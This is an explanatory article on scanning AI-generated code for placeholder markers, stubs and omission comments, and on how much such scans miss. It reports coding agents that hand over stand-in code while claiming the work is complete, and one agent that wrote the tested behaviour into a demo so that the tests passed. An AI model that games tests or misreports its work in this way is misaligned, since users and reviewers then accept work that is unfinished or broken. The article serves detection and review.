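# Placeholder markers and telltale comments in AI-generated code: how to scan for them and how much they miss

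## What a placeholder marker is and what a scan can tell you

A placeholder marker is a sign in source code that part of a program is still missing. It may be a comment that begins with TODO, an empty function, or a line that raises an error when other code calls the unfinished part. Programmers leave these markers for themselves and each other, and a simple text search finds them. Now that AI systems write code in bulk, the same search is also useful for checking their output, because they sometimes return a stand-in instead of the function the user asked for. The search can catch a marked stand-in before anyone relies on it, but it misses unmarked ones, so an empty result doesn't show that the code is finished.

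The systems discussed here are coding agents, AI models that read and edit files, run commands and submit code changes on instruction. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running the compiler or a test, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the outcome. This repeats until the task counts as complete. Unlike a code-completion assistant, which suggests the next line or block for a programmer to accept, an agent takes on the whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the user may see little besides the result.

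### From diff to merge

An agent edits a copy of the project's files. Version control software compares that copy with the last saved state and records the added and removed lines in a diff. A diff saved with a short message is a commit. Commits collect on a branch, a line of development that stays separate until someone merges it, making its changes part of the main code. People usually decide whether to merge in a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* says the page for a pull request includes the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks such as tests and builds, and the changed files, where reviewers comment on the diff.

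*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a feature description in ordinary language, writes code and tests, runs them, fixes what fails and prepares the pull request. Much of the code agents write is dropped before the final commit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final commits. Most agent pull requests are accepted, however. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 9,428 closed agent pull requests from 489 popular Python projects and found that maintainers had merged 7,293 of them, or 77%. The rate varied widely between agents, with 90% for OpenAI Codex and 38% for Devin.

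It is unclear how much AI-generated code people read. The dataset *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review. The share that nobody read is probably lower, since someone may have read a diff without leaving a trace. Still, for many changes, automated checks are the only review on record.

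A project can make those checks binding. A gate is an automatic check that stops a commit or merge when it finds a listed problem, and a scan for placeholder markers is among the easiest gates to build. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require approving reviews, passing checks or both before a merge. However, a required check with the status "skipped" counts as satisfied, and by default the rules do not apply to administrators.

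### Substitutions, bugs and deferred work

Suppose a user asks for a function that charges a customer's card through a payment provider, and the agent delivers one that returns "payment accepted" without contacting the provider. This is a substitution, meaning code delivered in place of the requested behaviour. A substitution can be a stub, which is a function without the logic you would expect from its name or description; a mock, which imitates a real component by giving prearranged answers; or a hardcoded result, which is a fixed value where there should be a computation.

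Whether a piece of code is a substitution depends on the request as well as the code. Mocks are common in tests, where they let a programmer try one component without starting all the others. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed test files, compared with 26% for other authors. A mock is therefore evidence that something is missing when it appears in code that handles live orders, but not when it appears in a test file.

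An ordinary bug is a real attempt that goes wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a session in which a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and assured the user that the tables would now exist. They did not, because the routine discarded any chunk of database commands that began with a comment, and every chunk did. Running the program revealed the bug, but a search for missing logic would not have found it, because the logic was present but faulty.

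With openly deferred work, the user has agreed to leave part of the code unfinished, for example by asking for a skeleton to fill in next week or accepting that card payments can wait. The resulting empty payment function may match a substitution line for line. A scan checks only the file, so it will flag both.

Sometimes nobody agreed to leave the payment function out, but the agent discloses in its completion report (its final message or the pull request description) that the function is a stub. The code is still a substitution, but the harm is small because the user can send the agent back, write the function by hand or decide to live without it. If the agent calls the same stub finished, the user has no reason to do any of these. Yang and colleagues call the result false assurance, in which developers accept incomplete work without checking it and later agents build on it because they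 depend on the record of what earlier agents did. They also stress that the quality of the work is separate from the accuracy of the report, since an agent can accurately report an unfinished task or misdescribe a successful one.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded the point, 69.3% of the claims overstated what the work achieved, and users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to resolve the matter. These figures cover all kinds of misstatement, including miscounted files and wrong diagnoses, so they do not give a rate for substitutions alone.

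Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish faulty implementation from inaccurate self-reporting in 16,118 episodes of friction between developers and agents. The first appeared in 17.82% of the episodes and the second in 22.58%. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of faulty implementation fell while that of inaccurate self-reporting rose. They counted only what a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation, so the data leave out stubs that nobody has found yet, which are the ones for which a scan would be most useful.

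### Technical debt and its self-admitted form

Research on placeholder markers grew out of an older idea about shortcuts. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an experience report on building financial software, Cunningham (1992) wrote that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt helps a team move faster if it soon repays the debt by rewriting the code. Until then, the time programmers spend on the imperfect code is the interest, and enough debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill. The code Cunningham had in mind worked, and customers might be perfectly content with it, but it was harder for programmers to extend later. Technical debt has since become the usual name for the hidden drawbacks of shortcuts in software generally.

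Self-admitted technical debt (SATD) is a shortcut in code that its author acknowledges in writing, usually in a comment. Potdar and Shihab proposed the concept in 2014 after studying comments in four large open-source projects, where they found such admissions in 2.4% to 31% of the files. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) gives "HACK: temporary workaround" as a typical wording. It also shows why catching an admission early is useful: in 159 projects built around language models, developers eventually removed 49.1% of such comments, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file. Despite the name, Potdar and Shihab never stated that the person admitting the debt had to be the person who wrote the code, as *Who (Self) Admits Technical Debt?* (2020) points out. This distinction matters in practice with agents, because a TODO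 may come from the model that skipped the work or from a developer who found the gap later.

SATD and substitution only partly overlap. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, collected 81 comments that both mention a generative AI tool and admit a debt. Seventeen concern incomplete code, including a commented-out function labeled "TODO created by Gemini" that only prints "TODO implement me". Another 33 concern design, typically code that exists but needs restructuring, and 17 concern missing or inadequate tests. A search for TODO returns all of these together. The researchers built the collection by searching for TODO, FIXME, HACK and XXX, so it excludes any stub without one of those words.

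### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that the search flags. Take a code change with 10 substitutions in it. A scan flags 8 functions, of which 6 are substitutions and 2 are harmless. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

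F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a scan cannot score well if either its precision or its recall is low. A scan that correctly flags one function out of the ten, and nothing else, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

Real tools can score close to the worked example. When Yang and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, it reached 78.75% precision, 59.71% recall and an F1 of 67.92%. With detailed guidance on what to check, its precision rose to 90.93%, its recall to 86.98% and its F1 to 88.91%. Most of the improvement was in recall, which you could not tell from F1 alone.

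Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to read the flagged items and count the mistakes. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 comments that a detector had marked as SATD and rejected 166, which puts precision at about 56%. Their check doesn't measure recall, which also depends on the problems the detector missed. Finding those means reading code it didn't flag.

Even then, readers may disagree about what counts. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) studied small models writing C++ from requirements documents. Two people labelled 100 of the generated functions without seeing the automatic results. The first counted 43 stubs and the second 57. The study's automatic stub test had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.91 against the first person's labels, and 0.82 and 0.86 against the second's. The sample held equal numbers from each of five automatic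 classes, three of them stub classes, so flagged functions were far more common in it than in the generated code as a whole, which tends to inflate the recall.

### Three cases, and the questions they raise

How much a scan can tell you about a substitution depends on the traces in the code. Some substitutions are labelled in words, with either a task tag (TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX) or a comment tell, a phrase in ordinary language such as "in a real implementation". Mahmud and colleagues put functions with such wording in a separate class, "placeholder". A word search finds these substitutions if its list contains the right words.

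Other substitutions leave structural markers in the code, such as an empty body, a bare `pass` (the Python statement that does nothing), or a raised `NotImplementedError`. Mahmud and colleagues count as stubs both empty bodies and bodies that only print something or return a constant. One of their examples is a function that should validate a website's HTML. Before the code, the model generated reasoning about parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, including the names of libraries to use. The function body it then generated contains only comments and `return true`, so it compiles but approves every page. Some functions have good reason to return a constant, however, so structural markers need careful interpretation.

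Some substitutions leave neither sign. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for Angular, a framework for web applications. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 behavioural tests but could not see the test code. The tests ran against a demo application, because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it. In 7 of those 12 runs, the agent wrote at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. In one of these 7 runs, the agent passed all 222 tests and declared the library complete in its final message. When the researchers disabled that library's column-resizing code, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Disabling the resizing code in a run whose demo did use its library made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The run with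 the unused library had working code in the demo and plausible code in the library, so a scan had no empty function to find, and an agent can make such a substitution without writing a TODO.

The announced share is the proportion of all substitutions that carry a task tag, a comment tell or a structural marker, with a substitution that carries several counted once. It sets a ceiling for any scan that works from markers:

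recall over all substitutions = announced share × recall among the announced ones

If half of a team's substitutions have telltale wording or a telltale shape and the scan catches 90% of those, it catches 45% of the total, and refining the word list can't raise that above 50%. To judge a clean result, a team therefore needs to know how well the scan catches substitutions with these signs and how many substitutions have none. The SATD literature mostly covers written admissions. It provides much less evidence about unmarked substitutions, because a study that starts from comments doesn't examine code without them.

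## Choosing which markers and phrases to search for

A scan should search for five kinds of markers: task tags, raised errors, empty bodies, telltale comments, and omission comments, which are notes such as "rest of code unchanged" that stand in for code. These markers differ in how reliably they indicate missing work and how much harm that missing work does when the program runs.

### A refund feature with eight functions

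Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent for a refund feature in Python. It should send money back through the payment provider, email the customer, refuse to refund an order twice, convert dollars to euros at the current rate, and read the customer's recent orders from the database. The shop also wants a common interface for payment providers, a fee calculation and a cap on the refundable amount. The agent delivers this file:

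```python
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod
from decimal import Decimal

def send_refund(payment_id, amount):
    # TODO: call the payment provider
    raise NotImplementedError("refunds not connected yet")

def notify_customer(email, amount):
    pass

def is_already_refunded(order_id):
    # In a real implementation, this would check past refunds
    return False

def to_euros(amount_usd):
    return amount_usd * Decimal("0.92")

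def recent_orders(customer_id):
    """Read the customer's recent orders from the database."""
    return [
        {"id": "A-1001", "total": Decimal("40.00")},
        {"id": "A-1002", "total": Decimal("15.50")},
    ]

class PaymentProvider(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def refund(self, payment_id, amount):
        raise NotImplementedError

def refund_fee(amount):
    # TODO(#482): remove the minimum fee in January
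    return max(amount * Decimal("0.02"), Decimal("0.50"))

def refundable_amount(total, already_refunded):
    return max(total - already_refunded, Decimal("0"))
```

| No. | Function | What the shop asked for | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `send_refund` | Payment through the provider | Raises an error |
| 2 | `notify_customer` | An email | Nothing |
| 3 | `is_already_refunded` | A check of past refunds | Always answers "no" |
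| 4 | `to_euros` | Conversion at the current rate | Uses a fixed rate |
| 5 | `recent_orders` | Orders from the database | Returns the same two invented orders |
| 6 | `PaymentProvider.refund` | An interface for providers | Defines that interface |
| 7 | `refund_fee` | A fee calculation | Calculates the fee |
| 8 | `refundable_amount` | A cap on refunds | Calculates the cap |

Functions 1 to 5 are substitutions. Function 6 is an abstract method, though it looks like a substitution, and the class for each payment provider has to implement it. Python doesn't allow code to create an object from a class that leaves the method out, so the error in function 6 is a second safeguard. The TODO in function 7 refers to issue 482 in the project's tracker and is about a later change to a calculation that already works.

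### Task tags

AntiSlop is a tool that searches code for signs of AI shortcuts. Its manual, *Introduction*, defines FIXME as a tag for incomplete work, HACK for a poor solution that needs revisiting, and XXX for an urgent problem. TODO is the general-purpose tag.

```javascript
function searchOrders(query) {
  // FIXME: only returns the first page
  return fetchPage(query, 1);
}
```

Computers ignore comments, so a tag has no effect when the program runs. The program's behavior depends on the code below the tag, which is an error in function 1 and a correct calculation in function 7. In the JavaScript example, staff would see one page of orders with no hint that there are more.

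The code below a tag may even be complete. For example, one developer's comment in Al Mujahid and Imran's collection is "TODO: test this Copilot generated code".

An issue number is a fair sign that the team knows about the remaining work, so a search pattern can skip markers that have one. AntiSlop's sample configuration searches for `TODO:`, with the colon directly after the word. This finds function 1 but misses function 7, where the issue number comes before the colon. It also misses "TODO implement me", which has no colon.

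### Raised errors

Most languages have a customary way to stop the program at an unfinished function. Python programmers raise `NotImplementedError`, and JavaScript programmers usually write `throw new Error("not implemented")`. Rust has a dedicated command:

```rust
fn exchange_rate(currency: &str) -> f64 {
    todo!()
}
```

The Rust compiler accepts this function even though it never produces a number. The program halts with an error message when it reaches `todo!()`.

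*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, uses a TODO followed by `NotImplementedError("implementation pending")` as its "explicitly unimplemented case". Function 1 follows the same pattern. In a second case, the function that other code calls raises the same error, but a finished version is directly below it under a different name. A scan flags both cases correctly, but the second may need only a one-line fix.

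A raised error is loud only if some code calls the function and nothing intercepts the error. Agents and people both write code like this:

```python
try:
    send_refund(payment_id, amount)
except Exception:
    pass
```

Here Python catches the error from function 1 and discards it, so the shop isn't warned that the customer got no money. AntiSlop has a separate category for this kind of error suppression, which is worth searching for near any function that raises `NotImplementedError`.

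Abstract methods are the main source of false alarms. NoEllipsis, a checker for incomplete AI-generated code, exempts methods marked with Python's `@abstractmethod`, so it would not flag function 6.

### Empty bodies

Python doesn't allow a function with no body at all, so programmers fill the space with `pass` or with three dots. In either case the function does nothing and returns `None`, Python's value for "no result". Other languages allow empty braces, or a body that only returns `null`:

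```javascript
function loadSettings(userId) {
  return null;
}
```

The effect of an empty function depends on its caller. The refund code doesn't use a return value from `notify_customer`, so the program keeps running and the customer never hears about the refund. Code that calls `loadSettings` and then reads `settings.theme` will crash at the line that reads it, which may be in a different file from the empty function.

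Many empty functions are legitimate. NoEllipsis also exempts empty constructors (functions that set up new objects), as well as Python files and classes that only describe what other code looks like. `return null` is harder to judge because it is also the normal result when a search finds nothing. It is a useful marker only when it is the whole body of a function whose name implies it should do more.

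NoEllipsis reports a function body of three dots as an error and one of `pass` as a warning, although the two behave identically. Its severity levels seem to reflect how likely a function is to be unfinished, and they are of little use for judging how much damage an unfinished one would do.

*RealBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models generate whole repositories, lists unfinished core modules and placeholder code that does nothing among the common failures. In one example, the request was for a tool to check text chunks and metadata in a database. The generated code could create, delete and clean up collections of data, but had no checking function. A marker search can't find a missing function, because there is no empty body to match.

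### Comment tells

Comment tells usually stand above code that runs without trouble:

```javascript
async function chargeCard(card, amount) {
  // Simulate the payment
  await new Promise(resolve => setTimeout(resolve, 500));
  return { status: "paid" };
}
```

This function waits half a second, as a real payment might, and reports success. Function 3 also returns a plausible result, because `False` is an ordinary answer to whether the shop has already refunded an order.

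Telltale comments vary far more in wording than task tags do. AntiSlop's manual lists several dozen words and phrases. The strongest evidence comes from phrases that contrast the code with a real version, such as "in production this would", or call it an imitation, such as "simulated", "dummy" and "placeholder". "For now", "simplified" and "temporary" are weaker evidence, since programmers also use them for deliberate choices in working code ("sorted by date for now"). The list also includes "approximately" and "roughly", which are ordinary words in any program that makes estimates.

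A borrowed list can also have gaps. AntiSlop's manual includes "in a real world" but not "in a real implementation", the phrase Mahmud and colleagues chose to illustrate the placeholder functions in their study. The comment in function 3 contains none of the manual's phrases. A pattern that accepts any word after "in a real" would match both "in a real world" and "in a real implementation".

A scan needs both word searches and structural searches to cover different models. In the same study, Qwen 3B produced fewer empty function bodies than the other models but more functions with placeholder wording.

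### Omission comments

When a model edits an existing file, it sometimes writes out the changed part and puts a comment in place of the rest:

```python
def process_order(order):
    check_stock(order)
    # ... rest of the function unchanged ...
```

This abbreviation is reasonable in a chat window, because a person will copy the changed lines into the right place, but a coding agent writes directly to the file. If its edit replaces the old function with this text, the payment and delivery steps disappear and `process_order` only checks the stock. An omission comment can therefore mean that the agent has deleted working code, whereas the other families mark code that was never written.

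The coding agent Koda checks for placeholder comments before it applies an edit. The check, in koda_core's *validate.rs*, looks for 14 phrases, including "rest of code", "existing implementation" and "unchanged methods". If the new text has one of them followed by three dots and the old text did not, Koda rejects the edit and asks the model for the actual code. Comparing with the old text is a good idea because it spares comments that were already in the file. But the matching is very strict. The phrase must come first and the dots last, so the check catches `// existing code ...` but misses `// ... existing code ...`. It also misses "rest of code unchanged" without dots. In that file the check covers only edits, so it wouldn't stop a model from overwriting a whole file with an abbreviated version.

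Models sometimes delete code without leaving a comment. *An Empirical Study of Python Library Migration Using Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to switch programs from one library to another and change nothing else. Some models, Llama in particular, removed unrelated code without any note, and many tests failed as a result. NoEllipsis has a command that checks for such deletions by comparing the new file with the original. By default it reports an error if the file has shrunk by 40% or if a function has disappeared. Its documentation warns that a complete but shorter rewrite can set off the size rule.

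### Ranking the families by danger

The danger depends mainly on whether anyone will notice the missing work before it does harm.

| Danger | Family | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Comment tell above a plausible value | The program continues with a wrong answer |
| High | Omission comment | A feature that used to work is gone |
| Medium | Empty body | An action doesn't happen, or a later line crashes |
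| Lowest | Raised error | The program stops at the unfinished function |
| Varies | Task tag | Depends on the code below the tag |

Omission comments rank below comment tells because the code they replace often has tests from before the edit, and those tests now fail. But a new stand-in that returns a plausible value may pass its tests. For example, a test that refunds a fresh order passes with function 3 in place, because `False` is the right answer for a fresh order, and the problem shows up only when the same order is refunded again.

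A team that fixes only the loud substitutions may also activate the silent ones. While function 1 raises its error, the shop can't send any refunds, so function 3 is harmless. Sooner or later someone will run into the error and write the missing payment call. The shop will then refund the same order as often as a customer asks.

This ranking is a reason not to rely on a tool's default settings. By default, AntiSlop searches only for stubs and placeholders it classifies as critical. It leaves phrases such as "in production this would" to optional profiles to avoid false alarms, but this excludes much of the most dangerous family. Reading and dismissing a harmless comment takes a few seconds, so the strong comment tells belong on the list from the start. The weak ones can wait until the team knows how often they occur in its own code.

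Functions 4 and 5 are as dangerous as function 3 but have no marker. Function 5 is arguably worse than function 4, because its docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, would reassure anyone who skims the file. *DecepEval* includes a similar function whose docstring describes removing trailing zeros from a version number. Because of one reversed comparison, the function keeps the zeros and cuts off other digits.

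### Why models write stand-ins

One explanation is that models imitate the human-written code and tutorials they learn from, which are full of TODOs and simplified examples. Witte (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on the Code Completion Performance*, ran a detector over 5.17 million Java files and found at least one admitted shortcut in 8.34% of them. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a literature review, describes an experiment in which researchers generated over 1,000 function bodies from 380 TODO-style prompts. The models often repeated the admissions word for word, including "TODO: check divide by zero". This is good evidence that a model will copy a TODO already in its prompt, but weaker evidence that training leads models to add TODOs unprompted.

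Witte's other results are inconclusive on this question. Three small models were worse at reproducing comments that admit a shortcut than ordinary comments. But the test measured how closely the output matched one particular original comment, so a model could do badly on it and still write many admissions of its own. The more specific idea that "in a real implementation" comes from tutorials is plausible, but neither work tests it.

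Missing information is a second explanation, with direct but limited support. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined conversations in which users asked for a web scraper, a program that extracts data from web pages. The model needed to see the page to write one, but it had no internet access. It sometimes delivered a script with invented names for the page's elements and added that the details would depend on the site. An agent without a payment provider's password or a connection to the database is in much the same position with functions 1 and 5. When users asked for the latest version of a library, however, the model only sometimes mentioned that its knowledge ended at a certain date, so the same kind of missing information can lead to either a marked stand-in or an unmarked one.

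The third explanation is that models cut corners to save tokens, the units of text they produce. AntiSlop's manual states this as fact but offers no evidence. The library migration study mentions token limits as a possible reason for the deleted code and calls this speculation.

The evidence that models stop short is better than the evidence about why. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they also told it to be as thorough as possible, it wrote 988, so it could evidently produce the full length. Ma and Liu suggest that training for concise answers may be responsible, but they did not test this, and they studied prose, not code. For code, *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) notes that models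 often leave out parts of a large piece of code when they reproduce it. This could be because models save output or, more simply, because long tasks are harder.

### Aider's benchmark and what came after

The best-known measurement of this habit comes from Aider, an open-source coding assistant. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, was "lazy" and wrote comments where code should be. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark built to provoke this behavior. Each of its 89 tasks, drawn from nine popular Python projects, asks the model to turn a method (a function that belongs to a class) into a stand-alone function. This takes little more than cutting and pasting, but the files are long, which makes a model more likely to abbreviate.

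The test checks that the new function exists and has about as many syntactic elements as the old method, and that the class has shrunk accordingly. It doesn't search for phrases, so an abbreviated function fails however its comment is worded.

Aider first had GPT-4 Turbo write its edits as pairs of text blocks, one to search for and one to replace it with. The model scored 20% and wrote lazy comments on 12 of the 89 tasks. When Aider switched to unified diffs, the most familiar kind of diff, the score rose to 61% and lazy comments appeared on only 4 tasks. The same change raised the previous version of GPT-4 from 26% to 59%, even though 28% of the files were too large for it to process.

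Aider's author suspects that a diff encourages rigour because it resembles data for a program more than a message to a person. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it shows that changing only the format can make the same model leave out much less code on the same tasks. Scores fell in both formats when the prompt included emotional appeals, saying that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000.

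A search for lazy comments would also have missed most of the failures. At 20%, the model failed about 71 tasks. Even if all 12 tasks with lazy comments were among them, the search would have found only about a sixth.

OpenAI responded in early 2024 with an update to GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce "laziness" in which the model doesn't complete a task, according to TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?*. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, as reported in Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024). But results from Aider's benchmark suggested the opposite, according to *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor.

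Later results are harder to compare. Aider kept counting lazy comments in its general benchmark, and a sample report from July 2024 shows none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 225 test cases. But those were small exercises, and even GPT-4 Turbo had been lazy on only two or three of 133 like them. SlopCodeBench, which has agents extend their own programs in stages, also calls current agents lazy, but for copying and pasting code when they should reorganise it. The closest successor to Aider's test may be a refactoring benchmark from Scale Labs with tasks from ten production repositories. In mid-2026 the top models scored well under 50% on it, but the score doesn't show how many failures involved missing code.

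Users still complain about placeholders. In *Suggestion for model improvement*, on Google's developer forum, Dylan_Rollins wrote that Gemini 3 Pro kept inserting heavily simplified code with comments such as "in a real implementation we would", even after being told that the code was for production. Rollins had not seen this in Gemini 2.5 or Claude Sonnet. Google replied that it would file a feature request. *Gemini 3.5 Pro (and Flash sometimes) refuses to produce complete code* describes getting comments where the logic should be, despite explicit instructions not to use placeholders, TODOs or mocks. Both posts are personal impressions without counts or a controlled comparison, so they can't show how often Gemini does this or whether it does so more often than other models.

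Reported examples are useful for choosing phrases. The typical comment in Aider's tests was "…include original method body…", a comment standing in for omitted code. A list based on GPT-4 Turbo's habits would miss the telltale comment that Rollins quotes, so a team should add phrases from the recent output of the models it uses.

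## How well keyword searches find admitted shortcuts

A longer list of search phrases doesn't necessarily work better. Researchers have been testing ways to find admitted shortcuts in comments since 2014, and in their tests four task tags did far better than a list of 62 phrases. But the share of admissions the tags find depends heavily on who wrote the comments. In the best-known test, the tags found 93% in one project and 21% in another.

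All these tests are limited to comments, so the recall figures below cover only written admissions. For example, an empty function with no comment doesn't count as a miss.

### A list of 62 phrases

For the 2014 study that introduced the concept of SATD, Potdar and Shihab read 101,762 comments and listed 62 recurring words and phrases, such as "hack", "ugly", "stupid", "give up", "at a loss" and "get rid of this". A search flags any comment that contains one of them.

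In *MAT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) later tried the list on ten Java projects. Its average precision was 0.729, but its average recall was only 0.070, because people word the same thought in too many ways. For example, the list includes "remove this code", which doesn't match a comment containing "remove this old implementation".

That comment comes from ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams. Potdar and Shihab's list did worst there, finding only 2.7% of the admissions, even though ArgoUML was one of the four projects they had read. The comment starts with "todo", so the list evidently had no entry for that word. When Guo and colleagues read a random tenth of ArgoUML's admissions, 92 of the 96 contained TODO. The list of colourful phrases had left out the most common marker, and a team that builds its own list from memorable examples could easily do the same.

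### A classifier trained on labelled comments

In 2017, Maldonado, Shihab and Tsantalis replaced the fixed list with a program that learns from examples. They labelled comments from ten Java projects by hand and used them to train a maximum entropy classifier, a statistical model that gives words and short word sequences a weight for or against each label and combines the weights. They trained it on nine projects and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on all ten.

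Their classifier looked for design debt (poor design) and requirement debt (unmet requirements). Requirement debt is closer to a stub because it means incomplete code. *Binary and multi-class classification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Arcelli Fontana, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier reached an F1 of 0.620 for design debt but only 0.403 for requirement debt.

Guo and colleagues rebuilt the classifier, because its code was not public, and gave it the easier task of deciding whether a comment admits any debt at all. Its precision was 0.682 and its recall 0.637, about nine times the recall of the phrase list. However, the classifier needs labelled data, and its recall fell to 0.471 when it had only one project to learn from.

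Maldonado's labelled comments became the field's standard benchmark. Most of the scores in the rest of this section come from tests on them, so their peculiarities affect those scores.

### MAT: four tags and no training

MAT, short for "Matches task Annotation Tags", flags comments that contain TODO, FIXME, XXX or HACK. It splits each comment into words, keeps only the letters and reduces each word to its basic form, so that "hacks" becomes "hack". It also matches tags at the start or end of a word, which catches typing errors such as "pleasefixme", but this raised the average recall only from 0.643 to 0.650.

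Guo and colleagues compared MAT with the phrase list, Maldonado's classifier, a neural network by Ren and others, and a text-mining program by Huang and others. Huang's program has one small classifier for each training project, and the classifiers vote on every comment. The table gives averages over the ten projects.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with one training project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
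| Phrase list | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.125 | Needs no training |
| Maldonado's classifier | 0.682 | 0.637 | 0.654 | 0.556 |
| Text mining | 0.761 | 0.655 | 0.696 | 0.488 |
| MAT | 0.888 | 0.650 | 0.722 | Needs no training |
| Neural network | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.563 |

(The F1 column averages the ten projects' F1 scores, so you can't calculate it from the other two columns.)

MAT had the highest precision, and only the neural network had a higher F1. The network's advantage in F1 was not statistically significant, and it depended on training with nine labelled projects. When trained on only one, the network fell well behind MAT.

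MAT's recall varied widely between projects. It was 0.933 for ArgoUML and 0.883 for JRuby, but 0.461 for Ant, 0.351 for EMF and 0.205 for the text editor JEdit. JEdit had 195 comments in which developers admitted shortcuts, but only 40 of them contained one of the four tags.

Some projects use their own tags. EMF's developers wrote TBD and REVISIT, and JEdit's often wrote "Note". When Guo and colleagues added such words for each project, recall rose from 0.351 to 0.595 for EMF and from 0.205 to 0.441 for JEdit. Precision fell from 1.000 to 0.898 for EMF and from 0.851 to 0.683 for JEdit. The gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the extra words after reading the same comments they tested them on. Still, a team usually knows its own habits and can easily make the same adjustment.

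Some of MAT's false alarms are ordinary sentences, such as "Copy the todo items after the model" in ArgoUML. Others are tags with nothing after them, such as a bare `// TODO:`, which the benchmark counts as non-admissions because nobody can tell what the developer meant. A scan for stubs should still report these bare tags, because one in a new function from a coding agent is worth checking.

Most of the misses are admissions in plain words, such as "this part sucks". One of them, from the database program SQuirreL, is "Not implemented", a clear admission of a missing function that a search for the four tags skips. MAT also misses "TO DO" with a space, which is easy to fix.

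### Why so simple a search did well

One reason is that developers often tag their admissions and rarely tag other comments. In the sample that Guo and colleagues read from all ten projects, 219 of 277 admissions (79%) contained a tag, compared with 38 of 3,420 other comments (1%). TODO made up 85% of the tags in those admissions. Programming tools encourage tagging. All seven development environments the researchers examined recognise TODO by default, and Eclipse lists tagged comments in a separate window and inserts TODO into some of the code it generates.

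The trained programs also rely heavily on these four words, so much of their training goes into learning what a programmer could have listed by hand. Maldonado's classifier, the text-mining program and MAT had 1,716 admissions in common, 80% of all those MAT found.

The benchmark is also biased towards tagged comments. Before labelling, Maldonado's team removed comments that seemed unlikely to admit debt, such as licence notices and commented-out code. They also removed Javadoc comments (the descriptions above Java classes and methods from which a tool builds the manual) unless they contained a task tag. An untagged Javadoc comment saying that a method is unfinished was therefore never labelled, so missing it couldn't lower MAT's score, but finding the same comment with a TODO could raise it.

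MAT found 2,150 of the 2,812 admissions in the benchmark, or 76%. This is higher than its average recall of 0.650 because ArgoUML, where MAT did best, supplies a third of all the admissions. Nobody knows how many untagged admissions the filter removed, but if it removed 500, for example, MAT's true recall across the whole benchmark would be 65%.

The filter also helped the trained classifiers by reducing 259,229 comments to 37,056, which raised the share of known admissions from about 1% to 7.6%. A classifier that wrongly flags a small fraction of ordinary comments will raise many more false alarms on the full set. MAT can't raise false alarms on the removed Javadoc comments because none of them has a tag.

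A newer test, with different labellers and without this filter, suggests that MAT's success is more than an artefact. Islam, Opu and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code*, drew 50,000 comments at random from the test code of 1,000 Java projects, Javadoc included. One team member, a software engineer with over ten years of industry experience, spent about 165 hours labelling the comments. A second person labelled 619 of them independently and agreed almost perfectly. After some exclusions, the set had 47,994 comments and 615 admissions. Of seven existing detectors, MAT did best with its four tags, reaching an F1 of 0.75 with moderate recall. Test code differs from production code, so this doesn't settle how large the bias in the older benchmark is.

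### Neural networks and language models

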